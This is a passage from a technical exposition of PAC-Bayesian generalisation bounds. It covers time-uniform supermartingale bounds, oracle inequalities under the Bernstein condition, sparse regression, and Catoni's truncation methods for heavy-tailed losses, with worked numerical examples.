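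As stated, however, the theorem has the same defect as Germain and colleagues' sub-gamma bound, because its condition averages over the prior and a single data point. As a counterexample, suppose one predictor has a loss of exactly ½ at every point, another has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and their prior probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.78, the condition allows K = 0.0013. For a posterior concentrated on the second predictor, the theorem limits the shortfall to 0.0020. The standard deviation of that predictor's training error is 0.005, so the shortfall exceeds the limit in about 35% of samples instead of at most 5%. Requiring the inequality for every predictor separately would repair the theorem but would need a larger K. The confidence level would also have to allow for error in the estimate of K.

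### Bounds that hold at every sample size

The bounds so far hold for a sample size fixed in advance. If an analyst keeps collecting data until the bound falls below some target, n depends on the data and the stated confidence no longer applies. A time-uniform bound holds for all sample sizes at once, with total failure probability δ.

The second-moment argument extends to this case with almost no extra work. Fix a weight η per data point, and for each predictor multiply together the factors

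exp(η(R − ℓ_i) − η²m(f)/2)

as the points arrive. Each factor has a mean of at most 1, so the expected value of the product after the next point is never above its current value. A non-negative process with this property is a supermartingale. The product's average over the prior is a supermartingale too, and it starts at 1. Markov's inequality limits the probability that such a process exceeds 1/δ at one chosen time. Ville's inequality gives the same limit for the probability that it ever does. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every sample size n and every posterior,

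R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/(ηn) + ηm(ρ)/2.

With η = 16/400 = 0.04 and the limit M = 18.75, the bound at n = 400 is still 1.00, so the extra protection does not loosen it. At other sample sizes the bound is looser than it could be, because η stays fixed. With 4,000 points and the same averages, the bound is 0.67, while a weight chosen for that sample size would give 0.51.

Haddouche and Guedj used this approach for heavy-tailed losses in *PAC-Bayes with Unbounded Losses through Supermartingales* (2022). The later version, *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses Through Supermartingales*, states bounded variance as its only assumption about the loss. In *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) show that the same steps recover many earlier results, including the general inequality of Alquier and colleagues, and make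 them time-uniform without loosening them. Bounds that compare the two errors through a convex function, such as Maurer's, need a different process that runs backwards in time. Making these bounds hold from the first data point onwards loosens them by at most a constant factor and a term of order ln ln n, but they are not loosened if they need to hold only from a chosen sample size onwards.

Any fixed-sample bound also becomes time-uniform through a union bound that gives each sample size n the share 6δ/(π²n²) of the failure probability δ, where π ≈ 3.14. Chugg and colleagues dismiss such union bounds as too loose, while Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call the loosening small. At n = 400, the union bound adds 12.5 to the KL divergence, which raises the bound in the running example from 1.00 to 1.56. If the KL divergence were 300, as it might be in a large model, adding 12.5 would increase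 the penalty by only about 2%.

Supermartingales also allow dependent data. Each factor must then have a mean of at most 1 given the earlier points, so the analyst has to bound the second moment conditionally on the past. The risk in the bound becomes the average, over the observed steps, of the expected loss at each step given the earlier data. This average is informative about future predictions only if the process continues to behave in the same way.

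### Higher and lower moments

A limit on a higher moment gives a faster rate. In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) assume a bounded p-th moment of the loss and obtain rates from 1/√n at p = 2 to 1/n as p goes to infinity. Using a method Alquier introduced in 2006, they split the loss into a part capped at a level a and the excess above it. In a bound like Catoni's with a fixed β, the KL divergence contributes a term of order a/n for the capped part, and the expected excess is of order 1/a^(p−1). These terms balance when a is about n^(1/p). *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* also uses truncation to handle squared error with unbounded data, so its constants depend on δ.

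The same split can convert an existing capped bound into an uncapped one. Since (ℓ − 2B)² is never negative, the excess ℓ − B is at most ℓ²/(4B), so adding m(ρ)/(4B) to the capped bound gives an uncapped bound. In the running example with B = 4, and with m(ρ) at most 1 as before, this raises the bound from 0.514 to 0.577.

Recent work has weakened the second-moment condition itself. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, derives PAC-Bayesian bounds from a moment of order 1 + ε, with ε between 0 and 1, and a rate of n^(−ε/(1+ε)). The one-sided argument shows where this rate comes from. For p between 1 and 2 and u ≥ 0, e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p, so the last term of the bound becomes

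(λ/n)^(p−1) × M_p/p,

where M_p is a limit on E[ℓ^p]. With p = 1.5, squared error needs only a finite third absolute moment of the prediction error, so its own variance may be infinite. In the running example with |w| ≤ 1, M_p is 6.31, the best λ is about 15, and the bound rises from 1.00 to 1.46.

Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extend the one-sided inequality from averages to more general functions of independent data. Their risk bound covers a whole class of predictors and depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. The bound contains no prior or posterior. They point out that one-sided guarantees do not always require a robust estimator, which changes the loss to limit the influence of extreme values. The ordinary empirical risk is enough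 for an upper bound on the risk, although a few extreme errors in the sample can still make that bound very large.

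## How fast the estimator approaches the best predictor in the model

The bounds so far limit the risk of one posterior, using numbers calculated from one sample. Statisticians often also ask how close the estimator comes to the best predictor in the model, f\*, and how quickly the gap closes as data accumulate. The gap is the excess risk, D(f) = R(f) − R(f\*). Statisticians call an inequality that limits it an oracle inequality, because only an oracle who knew the data distribution could identify f\*. Such an inequality gives a rate of learning, but it does not give a numerical bound on the risk itself, since R(f\*) is unknown.

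### From a computed bound to an oracle inequality

Alquier derives the simplest oracle inequality from the general bound for a loss between 0 and C. Averaging over training samples, instead of asking for a stated confidence, removes the term ln(1/δ):

average of R(ρ) ≤ average of [r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ] + λC²/(8n).

The Gibbs posterior ρ_λ minimizes the bracket, so replacing it there with any other distribution q can only increase the right-hand side. We may choose a q that depends on the unknown f\*, because nobody has to compute it. And since q does not depend on the sample, the average of r(q) is exactly R(q). Subtracting R(f\*) from both sides gives

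average of D(ρ_λ) ≤ D(q) + KL(q‖π)/λ + λC²/(8n), for every q.

A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ also requires the reverse inequality, which limits how far r(q) can exceed R(q). Using both inequalities doubles the last two terms and adds 2 ln(2/δ)/λ.

To get a rate, choose a q concentrated near the best parameter. Suppose the model is linear with d uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, so that D(w) = ‖w − w\*‖². Let the prior give each coefficient the distribution N(0, τ²), and let q have the same form with centre w\* and variance s². A small s² keeps D(q) = ds² low but raises the KL divergence. The best compromise is s² = 1/(2λ + 1/τ²), for which

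D(q) + KL(q‖π)/λ = [‖w\*‖²/(2τ²) + (d/2) ln(1 + 2λτ²)]/λ.

If λ is proportional to n, this expression is of order d ln(n)/n. As in the running example, the logarithm appears because the distribution narrows as n grows. The data determine each coefficient to within about 1/√n, which adds about ½ ln n to the KL divergence for each one.

But the term λC²/(8n) then leaves the same constant gap as in the computed bound. Making λ small enough to remove the gap slows the rate to √(d ln(n)/n). Getting the faster rate without the gap requires a tighter bound on the exponential moment.

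### The Bernstein condition

Hoeffding's inequality allows every predictor's training error to fluctuate as much as a loss between 0 and C possibly can. To compare f with f\*, however, we only need the fluctuations of the difference between their losses. If f is close to f\*, the two make nearly the same errors on the same points, and the difference hardly varies. The Bernstein condition makes this precise by requiring a constant K such that, for every f in the model,

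average of (loss of f − loss of f\*)² ≤ K × D(f).

Bounded least squares satisfies the condition when the class of predictors is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Expanding the squares gives

D(f) = E[(f − f\*)²] + 2E[(f\* − y)(f − f\*)].

The second term cannot be negative. If it were, a small step from f\* towards f would lower the risk and, by convexity, stay in the class, so f\* would not be the best predictor. So D(f) is at least E[(f − f\*)²]. The difference between the losses is (f − f\*)(f + f\* − 2y), and the second factor is at most 2√C in absolute value, so the condition holds with K = 4C. Alquier gives a more general proof for strongly convex losses, which compares f and f\* with their midpoint and yields K = 8C in this case.

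If the class is not convex, the condition can fail. Suppose the class contains only the constants −1 and 1, and y is 1 or −1 with a mean of 0.01. The constant −1 has an excess risk of 0.04, but its loss differs from that of the constant 1 by 4y, whose mean square is 16, so K must be at least 400. Moving the mean of y closer to zero makes the required K arbitrarily large. Adding all the constants between −1 and 1 restores the condition, and most of them predict better than either endpoint.

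The proof of the fast rate applies the change of measure to λ[D(f) − D̂(f)], where D̂ is the excess risk on the training data. When λ is at most n/C, Bernstein's inequality and the condition give

average of exp(λ[D(f) − D̂(f)]) ≤ exp(λ²K D(f)/n).

If λ is also at most n/(2K), the exponent on the right is at most λD(f)/2. The error in the estimate is then at most half of the quantity being estimated, so we can move it to the left-hand side. With λ = n/max(2K, C), the result is

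average of D(ρ_λ) ≤ 2[D(q) + max(2K, C) KL(q‖π)/n], for every q.

The weight is now proportional to n and no constant gap remains, so a bounded regression with d parameters reaches the rate d ln(n)/n. The other terms depend on the shape of the prior. With a Gaussian prior the bound contains ‖w\*‖², which a heavy-tailed prior replaces with a logarithm.

### Catoni's localised prior

The remaining logarithm comes from comparing the posterior with a prior that is spread over the whole model. Catoni replaces it in the proof with

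π₀(f) = π(f) exp(−λ₀R(f))/constant,

which already favours predictors with low risk. This prior depends on the unknown risk but not on the sample, so the theorem permits it. The analyst still computes the Gibbs posterior from the original π.

Catoni measures the complexity of the model by the largest value, over all λ₀, of λ₀ times the average excess risk under π₀. This dimension, d_π, is about d/2 in a regular model with d parameters. Taking λ₀ = λ/4 and q = π₀ makes the KL divergence zero, and under the Bernstein condition the bound becomes

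average of D(ρ_λ) ≤ 12 d_π max(2K, C)/n.

This bound has no logarithm, but its constant is larger. The table below shows the effect in the running regression, assuming that |x| and |y| never exceed 3, x has mean square 1, the true coefficient is 0.5, and the prior is uniform on slopes from −1 to 1. Then C = 36, K = 144 and d_π = ½. The entries are upper bounds on the expected excess risk.

| Training points | Hoeffding, best fixed λ | Bernstein condition | Bernstein condition and localised prior |
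|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| 40,000 | 0.16 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.00070 | 0.00043 |

A line drawn from the prior has an expected excess risk of 0.58. With 400 points, none of these bounds is below that, so none shows that the data helped. A line drawn from the ordinary Bayesian posterior would have an excess risk of about 0.00125. The discrepancy arises partly because the fast bound applies to a different estimator, a Gibbs posterior with λ = 1.39, whereas Bayes' rule uses λ = 800. Localisation begins to tighten the bound at about 91,000 points.

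*Risk bounds in linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2009) uses the same reasoning for least squares with errors of at most 1. It first obtains the rate d ln(n)/n and then removes the logarithm by localisation. *Linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2010) reaches the rate d/n for heavy-tailed outputs by truncating the loss differences. Flynn applies localisation to Gaussian-process regression. The prior in the proof is a Gibbs distribution with a smaller weight than the posterior, which removes up to a logarithmic factor from the rate.

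Localisation can also tighten a bound computed from data, although π₀ itself is unknown. The divergence from it satisfies

KL(ρ‖π₀) = KL(ρ‖ρ_λ₀) + λ₀[R(ρ) − r(ρ)] + ln(average of exp(−λ₀R) under π) − ln(average of exp(−λ₀r) under π).

The first term compares ρ with a Gibbs posterior, which the analyst can compute. By Jensen's inequality, the difference between the two logarithms is at most zero on average over samples. The only unknown left is R(ρ), which the bound already contains, so we can solve for it. For λ₀ below n/2 and a loss between 0 and 1, Catoni obtains

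average of R(ρ) ≤ average of [r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖ρ_λ₀)/λ₀]/(1 − 2λ₀/n).

If ρ is the Gibbs posterior with weight λ₀, the KL term vanishes, but the factor multiplying the training error rises from about 1/(1 − λ₀/(2n)) to 1/(1 − 2λ₀/n). At λ₀ = n/10, it rises from 1.05 to 1.25. The version of the bound that holds with a stated confidence also contains 2 ln(1/δ) instead of ln(1/δ).

Catoni illustrates this version with 1,000 points, δ = 0.01, a lowest training error of 0.2 and an empirical dimension of 10, which corresponds to roughly 20 parameters. The localised bound is 0.332, compared with 0.355 for the ordinary bound with the same Gibbs posterior. In the one-parameter running example, with squared error capped at 4, localisation makes the bound worse. At λ₀ = 38 for the scaled loss, localisation lowers the KL divergence from 3.3 to 1.7 but raises the confidence term from 3.0 to 6.0, and the bound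 is about 0.54 instead of 0.46. Catoni warns that the more elaborate results are generally better only for large samples, and advises practitioners to try "the simplest bounds first".

### Fixed inputs

Treating the inputs as fixed makes regression easier. Only the noise in the outputs is then random, and the error counts only at the training inputs. Dalalyan and Tsybakov (2008), in *Aggregation by exponential weighting, sharp PAC-Bayesian bounds and sparsity*, study the model y_i = f(x_i) + noise, where f may be any function, and predict with the mean of the Gibbs posterior. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² and any λ up to n/(4σ²), they prove that

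average of ‖f̂ − f‖² ≤ (average of ‖f_w − f‖² over w drawn from q) + KL(q‖π)/λ, for every q.

Here f̂ is the posterior mean, and ‖·‖² is the mean square over the n training inputs. The inequality requires no limit on f or on the predictors f_w, and the first term on the right has no factor of 2.

The proof uses Stein's identity to add a correction to the training error of f̂, which gives an unbiased estimate of its true error. The correction depends on how strongly each fitted value responds to its own output, and for a Gibbs posterior this response is proportional to the posterior variance V of the prediction. The training error of the posterior mean is lower than the posterior average of the training error by exactly V, averaged over the inputs. Together, the correction and this difference contribute −(1 − 4σ²λ/n)V to the estimate. This contribution is never positive when λ is at most n/(4σ²).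 Bayes' rule corresponds to λ = n/(2σ²), so the theorem covers a likelihood raised to the power ½ but not the ordinary posterior.

In the running example this means λ = 400. With the prior N(0,1) and a true coefficient of 0.5, the bound on the expected error is

[0.125 + ½ ln 801]/400 = 0.0087.

The actual error is about σ²/n = 0.0006. The bound is about 14 times too high, but still far tighter than the bounds for random inputs. However, calculating it requires the noise variance and the true coefficient, which is the quantity being estimated.

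Dalalyan and Tsybakov also prove weaker results for other noise distributions. If the noise is symmetric and has a finite moment of order s ≥ 2, and the distance between f and the predictors is bounded, the remainder is of order n^(−s/(s+2)). If only the variance is finite (s = 2), the remainder decreases at the slow rate 1/√n.

### Sparse regression

The same theorem handles regressions with more inputs than data points, if a few inputs are enough for good predictions. Dalalyan and Tsybakov give each coefficient a prior density proportional to (1 + |w_j|/τ)^(−4), with a very small τ. They take q to be this prior shifted to the target w\*. Shifting one coordinate by w\*_j adds at most 4 ln(1 + |w\*_j|/τ) to the KL divergence, so coordinates where w\*_j is zero add nothing. The penalty therefore grows with the number of non-zero coefficients, s, but only logarithmically with their size.

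Their inequality requires the inputs to be normalized but assumes nothing about how they are correlated. The Lasso, the standard method for such problems, minimizes the training error plus a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Its fast rates require conditions that limit how strongly the inputs are correlated. But Lasso estimates are easier to compute because the minimization is convex.

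In *PAC-Bayesian bounds for sparse regression estimation with exponential weights*, Alquier and Lounici (2010) improve the result in two ways. For fixed inputs, they fit least squares to every subset of at most n inputs and average the fits with exponential weights that penalize large subsets. This estimator comes from earlier work by Gilbert Leung and Andrew Barron. With p inputs in all, the penalty in its risk bound is of order σ²s ln(p/s)/n and does not depend on the size of the coefficients.

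Suppose there are 400 points and 1,000 inputs, each with mean square 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and five uncorrelated inputs have coefficients of 0.5. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.25. Dalalyan and Tsybakov's theorem bounds the expected error by 0.37, and the bound for averaged least squares is 0.092. If the five relevant inputs were known, least squares would have an error of 0.003. Much of this last gap is unavoidable, because Philippe Rigollet and Alexandre Tsybakov proved that no estimator can improve on the order σ²s ln(p/s)/n when the inputs are varied enough. This logarithm comes from having to find the relevant inputs, so localisation can't remove it as it does the ln n.

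Alquier and Lounici's main theorem allows random inputs and bounds the true excess risk with probability 1 − δ. It requires bounded inputs, light-tailed noise, and a known bound on the sum of the absolute coefficients. The rate is s ln(np/s)/n, with a constant that grows with the square of the largest possible prediction. In the example with five relevant inputs, suppose each input is 1 or −1 and the known bound is 2.5, the exact sum of the absolute coefficients. At δ = 0.05, the bound on the excess risk is about 810. It falls below 1.25, the excess risk of predicting zero, only with almost 380,000 data points.

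The theorem's weight λ is just as pessimistic, at 0.37 compared with 800 for Bayes' rule. Alquier and Lounici acknowledge that λ comes from a "rather pessimistic" upper bound and suggest choosing it by cross-validation instead. They also doubt that existing proof techniques can remove the limit on the coefficients, because the proofs rely on that limit to apply Bernstein's inequality.

### Models with redundant parameters

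When many parameter values give the same predictor, Wang and Yang replace d/2 with a smaller number, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) from algebraic geometry. The RLCT describes how quickly the prior probability of predictors with excess risk at most ε shrinks as ε goes to zero. If that probability is of order ε^a, the RLCT is a. In a regular model, a = d/2.

Wang and Yang assume a version of the Bernstein condition for exponential moments. They verify it for squared error when the predictions are bounded, the true regression function belongs to the model and the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The condition limits deviations in both directions, so their final bound contains only the population risk, and they need no limit that holds uniformly over the whole model. With probability 1 − δ, the averaged excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most a constant times

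[RLCT × ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀]/n,

where C₀ does not depend on n.

For networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, the RLCT is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that reproduces the true function. If that network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output, it has 61 parameters, so the RLCT is at most 30.5, even if the fitted network has a million parameters.

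Their other example is matrix completion, which predicts the missing entries of a table, such as users' ratings of products. Suppose a d₁ by d₂ table is 1,000 by 20 and has true rank 2, and the analyst fits a product of two matrices with inner dimension H = 10. This model has 10,200 parameters, so d/2 is 5,100, while the RLCT is only 1,090. However, the remainder C₀ weakens the result because, under the theorem, it can be of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. Here that is 102,000 before the logarithm, compared with about 15,000 for RLCT × ln n at a million observations. The theorem gives the rate for very large n but may not be very informative for samples of ordinary size.

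The running regression has no redundant parameters, and the integral behind C₀ can be calculated directly. With |x| at most 3, a uniform prior on slopes from −1 to 1, 400 points and δ = 0.05, the bound on the averaged excess risk is about 12 at a nearly optimal weight. This bound is uninformative, since no slope in the range has an excess risk above 2.25. In singular models, Wang and Yang note that the RLCT is also hard to estimate from data because it depends on the rank of the true matrix or the size of the smallest correct network.

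## Catoni's truncation for heavy-tailed data

Heavy-tailed data loosen bounds that contain the ordinary empirical risk. They also rule out the reverse inequality, which an excess-risk bound needs, because the exponential of a heavy-tailed loss has an infinite mean. Catoni passes the data through a function that grows slowly or levels off, so that the bounds require only a finite variance. The method is easiest to follow when estimating a single mean.

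### Estimating one mean

Suppose n independent numbers have mean m and variance σ², and nothing else is known about their distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, the sample mean is within σ/√(nδ) of m with probability at least 1 − δ. Catoni (2011), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proves that this can hardly be improved for the least favourable distribution, and proposes another estimator whose error is at most

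σ√{2 ln(2/δ)/[n − 2 ln(2/δ)]}.

The table below gives the error bounds for n = 1000, in units of σ. The last column gives the sample mean's error for Gaussian data.

| Failure probability δ | Sample mean, finite variance | Catoni's estimator, finite variance | Sample mean, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.141 | 0.086 | 0.062 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.124 | 0.104 |
| 0.000001 | 31.6 | 0.173 | 0.155 |

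As an example of the second row, suppose each number is 1000σ or −1000σ with a total probability of one in a million, and zero otherwise. The variance is then σ². A sample of 1000 contains one of the large values with probability of about 0.001, and when it does, the sample mean is off by σ.

Catoni's estimator is the value θ that solves

Σ ψ(α(Y_i − θ)) = 0,

where ψ is close to the identity near zero and levels off or grows only logarithmically further out. If ψ were exactly the identity, the solution would be the sample mean. The constant α determines where truncation begins, and its best value here is 0.122/σ. In a sample with one value of 1000σ and 999 zeros, the estimate is then 0.006σ if ψ levels off at ln 2, and 0.073σ with the logarithmic version.

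This α depends on both σ and δ. Choosing α = √(2/(nσ²)) removes the dependence on δ but raises the limit at δ = 0.001 from 0.124σ to 0.193σ. If σ is unknown, Catoni uses Oleg Lepski's method. The analyst computes an interval for each of many assumed values of σ and takes the midpoint of the smallest interval that is consistent with all the larger ones. If σ is known only to within a factor of 100 in either direction, the limit becomes 0.34σ. The analyst can't report this limit as a number because it contains the unknown σ. To report a numerical interval, the analyst needs an upper limit on the variance or on the kurtosis (the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by σ⁴).

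For any fixed distribution, the sample mean's disadvantage disappears as n grows, and Catoni suggests this is one reason nobody had noticed that it could be improved. In simulations with 100 to 2000 points from mixtures of two or three Gaussians, the new estimators shortened confidence intervals by more than 25% in some cases. Unlike most of robust statistics, which may replace the mean with another measure of the centre, such as the median, Catoni's estimator still targets the mean and truncates only at much higher values.

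### The truncation function

The version of ψ that levels off is

ψ(x) = −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and ψ(x) = ln 2 for x > 1,

with ψ(−x) = −ψ(x) for negative arguments. It hardly changes small values (ψ(0.1) = 0.0998) and never exceeds 0.693. Its useful property is that for every x

−ln(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ ln(1 + x + x²/2).

The proof starts from the product

(1 − x + x²/2)(1 + x + x²/2) = (1 + x²/2)² − x² = 1 + x⁴/4.

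Since the product is at least 1, its logarithm is at least zero, so the lower limit never exceeds the upper one. Between 0 and 1, ψ equals the lower limit, so it satisfies both inequalities. Above 1, the lower limit falls from ln 2 while the upper limit is at least ln 2.5, so the constant ln 2 lies between them. Replacing x with −x exchanges the two limits and reverses their signs, so the inequalities also hold for negative x.

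The upper limit takes the place of an assumption about exponential moments. It gives

average of exp(ψ(αY)) ≤ 1 + αE[Y] + α²E[Y²]/2 ≤ exp(αE[Y] + α²E[Y²]/2).

The left-hand side is finite even if exp(αY) has an infinite mean. Multiplying over n independent points and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/(αn)) Σ ψ(αY_i) ≤ E[Y] + αE[Y²]/2 + ln(1/δ)/(αn).

With the best α, the last two terms add up to √(2E[Y²] ln(1/δ)/n). Applying the same argument to −Y gives the opposite inequality. Catoni's estimator solves for θ, which replaces E[Y²] with a quantity close to the variance.

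### Truncation inside the PAC-Bayesian proof

The step from one mean to a posterior uses the change of measure as before. Let ℓ_i(f) be the loss of f at point i, m(f) its second moment, and

r_ψ(f) = (1/(αn)) Σ ψ(αℓ_i(f))

the truncated empirical risk. Take h(f) = αn[r_ψ(f) − R(f)] − α²n m(f)/2. By the inequality for ψ, the average of exp(h(f)) over training samples is at most 1 for every f, and so is its average over the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior then satisfies

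r_ψ(ρ) ≤ R(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/(αn) + αm(ρ)/2.

The same inequality holds with R and r_ψ exchanged. For a non-negative loss, the exchanged version resembles the earlier second-moment bound with r_ψ in place of r, and it is never looser because ψ(x) ≤ x for positive x. In the earlier example, where one point in a thousand has an extra error of plus or minus 100, the second-moment bound was about 55 for a sample without any such point. One such point adds 25 to the ordinary empirical risk, which raises the second-moment bound to about 80. It adds only 3.2 to the truncated risk, so the truncated bound is about 58.

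In 2019, Matthew Holland used a truncated risk estimate of this kind to derive a PAC-Bayesian bound, assuming that the first three moments of the loss are bounded. The posterior that minimizes the bound is a Gibbs posterior with the truncated estimate in place of the empirical risk. For squared error, the third moment of the loss is the sixth moment of the prediction error, so this assumption excludes quite a few heavy-tailed distributions that the methods below allow.

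### Truncating differences between losses

Audibert and Catoni (2011), in *Robust Linear Least Squares Regression*, truncate the difference between the losses of two predictors. Truncating each loss separately isn't enough for a fast rate in regression, because the noise enters every squared error and keeps the second moment of the loss large even for the best predictor.

In the running example, with standard Gaussian x and independent noise e, the losses of a line with slope 0.5 + Δ and the best line differ by

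x²Δ² − 2xeΔ.

The second moment of this difference is 3Δ⁴ + Δ² when the noise variance is 0.25. For Δ = 0.05 it is 0.0025, about the same as the excess risk. The second moment does not depend on the fourth moment of the noise, which may therefore be infinite.

Audibert and Catoni compare two predictors through the score

S(f, f′) = Σ ψ(α[(y_i − f(x_i))² − (y_i − f′(x_i))²]).

A positive score means that f′ does better than f on the truncated data. The min–max estimator is the f whose largest score over all competitors f′ is smallest. Without truncation, S(f, f′) would be αn[r(f) − r(f′)], so the least-squares fit would be the best competitor for every f and would also be the min–max estimator. With truncation, the score is no longer a difference between one number for f and another for f′, and choosing f requires comparisons with many competitors.

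Their theorem assumes a model that is linear in its parameters, with the parameters restricted to a bounded convex set. The inputs need finite fourth moments. For the noise, a finite fourth moment is enough, and a longer version of the bound needs only a finite mean of (input × error)² for each input. If n is large enough compared with d, the excess risk is then at most of order

[d + ln(1/δ)]/n

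with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ. The estimator does not depend on δ, since the theorem's α depends only on the noise level, the size of the model and the kurtosis of the data.

The theorem leaves two of its numerical constants unspecified, but it does give the factor in front of ln(1/δ):

8χ(2√κ′ σ + √χ T)².

Here σ² is the risk of the best predictor, T is the largest root-mean-square difference between two predictors in the model, and χ and κ′ are the square roots of the kurtoses of the inputs and the noise. In the running example with |w| ≤ 1, χ = κ′ = √3, σ = 0.5 and T = 2, so the factor is 216. At n = 400 and δ = 0.05, this part of the bound alone is 1.6. Predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of 0.25, and the bound can fall below that only with at least about 2,600 points.

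The kurtosis of the inputs can also grow with the dimension. For Gaussian inputs, χ is √3 in any dimension. For a histogram, which predicts a constant in each of d equal intervals, χ is √d because each basis function is nonzero on only one interval. The required sample size is then of order d² instead of d.

### Ordinary least squares and ridge regression

Audibert and Catoni also prove bounds for estimators without truncation. Their first result covers ridge regression, which minimizes the training error plus γ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Let ν_1, ..., ν_d be the eigenvalues of the matrix of mean products of the inputs. Ridge regression replaces the dimension with

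d_γ = Σ ν_i/(ν_i + γ).

For two inputs with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, a penalty of γ = 0.1 gives d_γ = 0.91 + 0.09 = 1, so the weak direction hardly counts. With γ = 0, ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares and d_γ is the number of linearly independent inputs. If the mean squared error at each x is at most σ², the excess of the penalized risk over its minimum is at most

σ²[30d_γ + 1,000 ln(3/δ)]/n.

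The moment conditions are weak, but the result holds only for n above a threshold that depends on δ and the distribution and can be arbitrarily large. Even if it applied to the running example at n = 400, the bound for least squares would be 2.58, while no slope between −1 and 1 has an excess risk above 2.25. The actual expected excess risk is about 0.0006.

The second result states the required sample size. It assumes that the noise has a finite fourth moment and that the ratio of a predictor's largest squared value to its mean square has a finite maximum P over the model. For δ of at least 2/n, the excess risk of least squares is at most

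1920P √E[(y − f\*(x))⁴] × {[3Pd + ln(2/δ)]/n + (4Pd/n)²},

if n is more than 1280P²[3Pd + ln(2/δ) + 16P²d²/n]. In the most favourable case, a single input that is always 1 or −1, P is 1. The theorem then needs about 8,600 points at δ = 0.05, and with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 the bound at that sample size is 0.65.

P is never smaller than d. For uncorrelated inputs with mean square 1, the largest value of the ratio at a given x, over all coefficients, is the sum of the squared inputs, which has mean d. Audibert and Catoni's statement that P behaves like a constant for the Fourier basis and like √d for wavelets therefore cannot be right. With P at least d, the leading term is at least of order d³/n, and ten inputs require at least 39 million points. The theorem still shows that the error probability of least squares can fall exponentially, down to 2/n, even when the noise has no exponential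 moments.

### The simulations and the cost of computing the estimator

Finding the exact min–max estimator would require comparing every candidate with every competitor. Audibert and Catoni use a shortcut that starts from the least-squares fit. It ranks the points by how soon a small change in the fit would truncate them, drops the top ones, refits, and accepts the new fit if it scores better against the earlier ones. The shortcut takes about fifty times as long as least squares and has no theoretical guarantee. The theory suggests an α of order 1/σ², so they tried eight values around an estimate of 1/σ², each three times the last. They started with the smallest and increased α until the result differed from least squares.

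They simulated training sets of 200 to 2,000 points with one, two or ten inputs. In the simplest design, the inputs were independent standard Gaussian variables with coefficients of 10, and the noise was multiplied by 10. The table below gives the excess risk for ten such inputs and 1,000 points, averaged over 1,000 training sets.

| Noise | Least squares | Min–max estimator | Sets where the two differed | Sets where min–max was better |
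|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture, 10% of variance Gaussian | 1.03 | 0.23 | 950 | 946 |
| Mixture, 40% of variance Gaussian | 1.02 | 0.90 | 262 | 249 |
| Heavy-tailed, symmetric | 16.4 | 7.9 | 253 | 242 |
| Heavy-tailed, asymmetric | 10.7 | 5.9 | 211 | 195 |

In the mixtures, about one point in 200 has a large fixed error and the others have Gaussian noise. The estimator usually either left the least-squares fit unchanged or improved it. When it changed the fit, it excluded between 1 and 150 points, often about 30.

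The averages for the heavy-tailed noise are less reliable than they look. The symmetric version of this noise has a variance of about 160, not 1 as Audibert and Catoni state. With one input and 200 points, the expected excess risk of least squares is therefore about 81, but the average over their 1,000 training sets was 7.7, because the very large errors that dominate the expectation are too rare to appear in most simulations. The shortcut can also leave a very poor least-squares fit unchanged. With two trigonometric functions and 200 points, the averages were 43.9 for least squares and 39.7 for the min–max estimator, and most of both came from training sets where this happened.

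They also tried standard methods of robust regression. Minimizing absolute errors did worst, because it estimates the median of y for each x instead of the mean. Several others, including Huber's loss, did well when the noise was strong but could produce the wrong function when it was weak. The S-estimator, which minimizes a robust measure of the spread of the errors, almost always improved on least squares, but by much less than the min–max estimator when the noise was strong.

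### A robust estimate of every mean product

Catoni (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Gram Matrix and Least Squares Regression*, later gave a simpler method with explicit constants. The Gram matrix G = E[xxᵀ] of the inputs x determines the mean square of every linear combination u·x, which is uᵀGu. Catoni estimates each of these mean squares with the truncated mean estimator and uses a PAC-Bayesian bound to control the errors in all directions u at once. The method assumes only a known upper bound κ on the kurtosis E[(u·x)⁴]/E[(u·x)²]² in every direction. For Gaussian data, κ = 3.

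Regression becomes a special case if the output is added to the list of inputs. The prediction error y − w·x is then one combination of the d + 1 variables, and its mean square is the risk of w. Suppose that a quadratic estimate of these mean squares has a relative error of at most η in every direction. The w that minimizes the estimated risk then satisfies

R(w) − R(w\*) ≤ [η/(1 − η)]² R(w\*).

The excess risk reaches the fast rate because it depends on the square of η. From the minimizer w of the estimated risk, equal steps in opposite directions raise the estimate by the same amount, so the true risks at the two endpoints can differ only because of estimation error. If each step has mean square a² and points along w − w\*, this difference is 4a√(R(w) − R(w\*)), while estimation error can account for at most roughly 2η(R + a²). Choosing a² = R therefore bounds the excess risk by about η²R.

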